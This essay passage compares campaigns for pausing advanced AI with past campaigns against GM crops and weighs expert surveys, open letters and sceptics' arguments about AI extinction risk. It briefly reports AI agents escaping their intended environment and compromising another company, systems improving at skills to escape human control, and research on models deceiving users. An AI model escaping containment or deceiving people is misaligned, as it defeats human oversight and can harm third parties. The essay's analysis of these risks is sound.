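Transformer replies to Leicht that persuading insiders has not worked. In a 2025 poll, extinction came last among the public's concerns about AI, so legislation may not address it at all without help from more popular causes. McCoy adds that Congress will pass some kind of AI law anyway, and that whoever organises will shape it. Leicht concedes a "huge epistemic gap" between insiders and everyone else, and says he has no solution to it. His objections are a good reason to choose demands carefully, but they do not show that insiders could win without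 public pressure.

### Where the comparison fails

| | GM crops | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Worst harm feared | Illness, damage to wildlife, lost livelihoods | Human extinction |
| Evidence | Tests on the crops that people would eat | Tests on current systems, while the greatest fears concern future ones |
| Benefit to ordinary people | Hardly noticeable | Direct, and often part of daily life |
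| International rivalry | Mostly about trade | Strategic competition between the United States and China |
| Who could refuse | One government or supermarket chain | The United States for a while, but a lasting pause may need a treaty |
| Protesters from within the field | Few | Some AI researchers |

Rivalry between countries makes a pause in AI development much harder to win than a ban on GM maize. Austria could ban the maize without worrying about whether Argentina grew it. But if an AI system built anywhere could kill everyone, a pause in one country offers only partial protection. Some politicians who take the danger seriously therefore want their own country to develop AI faster, so that China does not get ahead. Harrison thinks the United States could still impose a temporary pause alone, because it controls so much of the supply of advanced chips. People in China also worry about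 AI, according to Euronews' *Enter the hoax buster* (2026), so an agreement may not be hopeless.

The case for precaution is stronger for AI than for GM food, because regulators can withdraw a harmful food but could not undo human extinction. But a mistaken pause could do far more harm than Europe's restrictions on GM crops did, because AI may bring much larger benefits. Scientists could feed GM maize to rats for two years, but they cannot run a similar test on an AI system that nobody has built. Past experience therefore provides less reassurance about AI than about GM food, but also less direct evidence of danger.

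Harrison also points out that many AI researchers are themselves protesting, whereas Greenpeace and farmers led the GM campaigns. Harrison suggests a closer parallel is the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a journal founded by scientists who had worked on the first atomic bombs. In genetics, Paul Berg and his colleagues similarly asked for a pause in their own research in 1974, long before anyone had planted a GM crop.

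## What AI experts think, and what activists can claim from it

Campaigners against GM food could always find some scientists who agreed with them, but most scientific bodies did not. AI safety campaigners often say the leading experts are on their side. Whether that is true depends on which claim the experts are said to support. A researcher can think AI might cause a catastrophe without thinking it likely or imminent, and someone who thinks it both likely and imminent may still oppose a pause.

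### Whether AI could cause a catastrophe

The most widely shared view among experts is that the danger deserves attention. In May 2023 the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. It says that reducing that risk should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

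Surveys also reach people who would never sign such a statement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that 78% of the AI experts surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The experts who knew least about AI safety were the least worried. Learning about the subject may have worried the others, or they may have studied it because they were already worried. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that in 2022, in response to a more specific question, 36% of 327 language-technology researchers said AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe on the level of nuclear war.

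Researchers at the University of Queensland and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed 272 experts anonymously, in three rounds, for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to have catastrophic results by 2030 if people carried on as usual. With practical precautions, five stayed above 10%, including cyberattacks, unemployment and environmental harm. "Catastrophic" could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy, according to the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026). A single bad hurricane can cost $100 billion, so the study is not evidence about extinction.

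The nearest equivalent to the National Academies' review of GM crops is the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs and about 100 experts help write. The 2026 edition judged that existing systems could not yet escape human control permanently, but were improving at the skills they would need to do so. It recommended no particular policy. The team had already published an interim update in October 2025 because the field moves so fast, according to Transformer's article *Yoshua Bengio*.

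### How likely researchers think it is

The best-known figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in 2023. The group invited people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied, about 15% of those it reached. Participants answered one of three questions about human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

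| Cause of extinction or disempowerment | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are two to three times the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. If five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 54%, the median is 5% and the mean is 16%. The median describes the typical researcher better, so a campaigner who quotes only the mean is choosing the more frightening number.

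The answers also depended on the wording. The median probability of extinction from losing control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI in general, even though the first is only one way the second could happen and so cannot be more likely. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the result suggests that many were giving an impression rather than a calculated estimate.

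The computer scientist Tom Dietterich made a similar complaint in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, where he doubted that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis". Another researcher, who had ignored her own invitation, suspected that such surveys attract junior people and people keen to make themselves heard. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers a different criticism, that only some participants saw each extinction question, by pointing out that everyone who completed the survey also answered a question about "extremely bad" outcomes, with similar results. That does not address the low response rate. Because 85% of the people invited never replied, half of the respondents are only about 7.5% of those invited, and the views of those who didn't reply can only be inferred.

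Self-selection can make a large difference to survey results. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the median audience member put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at about 50%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). AI researchers gave a median of 5% on almost the same question.

A team at University College London found that only 3% of AI researchers worried most about existential risk. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* presents this as a corrective to media hype. The finding does correct the idea that researchers think mainly about extinction, but it doesn't contradict the AI Impacts figures, because someone can consider extinction 5% likely and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening.

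### The warnings of autumn 2026

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, because he thought AI could cause human extinction. His post about it had more than 150 million views within days (Forlini, 2026, in *Fortune*). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), publicly backed him. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (Fortune, 2026). But he considered the risk from current models low, as *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) also reports.

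Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that some people dismissed Hubinger's post as fear marketing because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. That explanation does not fit Coxon, who left two months before he would have received his equity (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). Giving it up is good evidence that he was sincere, though he could still be wrong.

A company known for worrying about safety probably attracts worried employees, but researchers elsewhere gave similar or higher figures. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving put it at about 50% in his 2026 *Time* essay, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*.

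These people know more than outsiders about what the newest systems can do. But there are only a few of them, and journalists quoted them because their numbers were alarming, so their estimates cannot replace the survey median. Axios adds that people inside a lab may use "10%" as shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

### How soon it might happen

In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar 2022 survey. Insiders in 2026 had much shorter timelines in mind. Coxon wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined its board, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control "in the very near term" (Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction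 warning*).

Their main reason is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better one, which designs a better one still. If each step is faster than the last, people may have little time to notice and fix a problem. In *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, Olson (2026) reported a joint warning about this from AI pioneers and executives in September.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewees agreed that AI could in principle improve itself but disagreed about when, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at leading labs. Lab employees are worth listening to because they see unreleased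 systems, though their views call for some caution because they have bet their careers on rapid progress.

The sceptics' position has become harder to defend since those interviews. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Conitzer (2026) argues that AI's abilities in programming, mathematics and research have made self-improvement plausible, but that nobody has a clear framework for predicting how it would turn out. On that view, experts can be fairly confident that self-improvement may start soon and still have no good way to estimate the probability of extinction.

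### Whether development should pause

Support for a pause is harder to establish, though it seems to be growing. In the 2023 survey, about 35% of researchers thought slower progress over the next five years would be best for humanity, 38% preferred faster progress and the rest preferred the current speed. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of respondents to a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys polled different people, so they can't measure a trend precisely. "Slowing or stopping" also covers very different policies, so that majority could include researchers who want six more months of testing as well as those who want a permanent ban.

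Many experts also remain hopeful. In a 2025 Pew Research Center comparison, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. As with GM food, the experts were much more favourable than the public. Yet over half of each group worried that the government would regulate AI too little.

The signatories of the most important open letters asked for very different things. In October 2025 Hinton, Bengio and many others signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which Fortune (2026) described as careful and slightly vague.

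| Statement | Request | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Make the risk a global priority | None given |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibit it until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | None given |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | US support for an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research | None given |

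The employees wanted the means to slow down, in case the world needs them. Anthropic took a similar position in June, when it asked AI labs, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models start building their own successors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

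Even people who agree about the danger disagree about how to respond. In October 2026, Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, which urged safety-minded employees to leave the leading companies. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei evidently thinks a worried person can do more good by running a leading company carefully, but if Bengio is right, such a company mostly speeds up the AI race.

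Competition is the main practical objection to a pause. A Treasury official quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) said that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* also considers a slowdown unlikely, because the companies have incentives not to slow down. This objection is about whether a pause would work, and experts on neural networks have no special authority on that question.

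### What the sceptics argue

Many sceptics work on the harms that AI already causes. *Measuring the Machine* reports that virtually all critics of the 2023 open letters complained that the letters neglected these harms. Some noted that several signatories ran the companies that could have paused development. Joanna Bryson, who studies AI ethics, called the extinction statement "openly regulatory interference". Executives may well prefer to discuss future dangers, since rules about present ones would cost them money now. But that motive cannot explain why Hinton or Bengio signed, and it doesn't show that the danger is small.

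The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more fundamental objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect even very capable AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, because businesses and regulators will not hand important decisions to systems they have no reason to trust. People would then have decades to find and correct faults.

This argument is strong when applied to hospitals, banks and power stations, but weaker when applied to recursive self-improvement, which could happen inside one company without anyone else adopting anything. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a system built in a laboratory could gain power that nobody had chosen to give it. Axios reported that in 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and compromised another company, Hugging Face. The escape shows that containment can fail, though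 it was far less serious than a loss of human control.

### Forecasts and feeding trials

Other researchers could check Séralini's claims about GM maize by feeding it to more rats, but nobody can test a superintelligence that does not exist yet. If the pessimists are right, the decisive evidence may also arrive too late to act on, as the title of Irving's essay warns.

In an earlier essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor compare extinction estimates with two more reliable kinds of forecast. Insurers can count past accidents, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from well-tested laws. Forecasters of human extinction have no past cases and no such theory, so their numbers are personal judgements. This also weakens the popular comparison of AI with nuclear power and aviation, where engineers base failure rates on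 tests and millions of flights. Neil Thompson of MIT, whose team helped to run the study of 272 experts, says that risks at this level would be intolerable in those industries. He is right about how little risk people accept from them, but an AI researcher's 10% estimate isn't based on comparable evidence.

A shaky estimate doesn't justify assuming that the risk is zero, because that would also be a guess. Governments have to decide before the evidence is complete, and how much risk they should accept depends partly on values. Meanwhile, researchers can test parts of the forecast, such as whether current models deceive their users or break out of test environments. People should raise or lower their estimates depending on the results.

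Signatures are weaker evidence than trials or surveys. People choose whether to sign, and nobody counts those who read the letter and declined. A short, vague text also attracts people who disagree about almost everything else. The signed 2015 statement on GM food did not overturn a consensus that rested on hundreds of studies. The AI letters have more distinguished signatories, but Hinton's signature still shows only what he thinks and that his view is not a fringe one.

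### Where campaigners match the experts and where they go further

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a treaty, accurately reports that in 2023, 38% of survey respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at everything. But it also claims "a broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat. If a 5% chance counts as significant, about half the respondents agreed, which is a large share but not a consensus. Another proposal for limits, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), is more candid about the disagreement, predicting that a survey of American and Chinese experts would currently produce contradictory answers and "no clear majority".

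PauseAI can accurately say that leading scientists take the risk of extinction seriously. It can also cite Hinton and Bengio in support of prohibiting superintelligence, because both signed a statement calling for that. But it would overstate its support if it counted everyone who signed the 2023 statement, or the 1,171 employees, as supporters of a pause. In a poll reported by Common Dreams, 68% of likely voters backed a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. This is a good democratic argument for the bill, but it does not strengthen the scientific one.

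Critics who accuse the campaigners of panic have a similar problem, because there is a scientific consensus that GM food is safe but none that advanced AI is. They can still point out that the typical researcher in 2023 thought extinction unlikely, and that nobody has shown otherwise.
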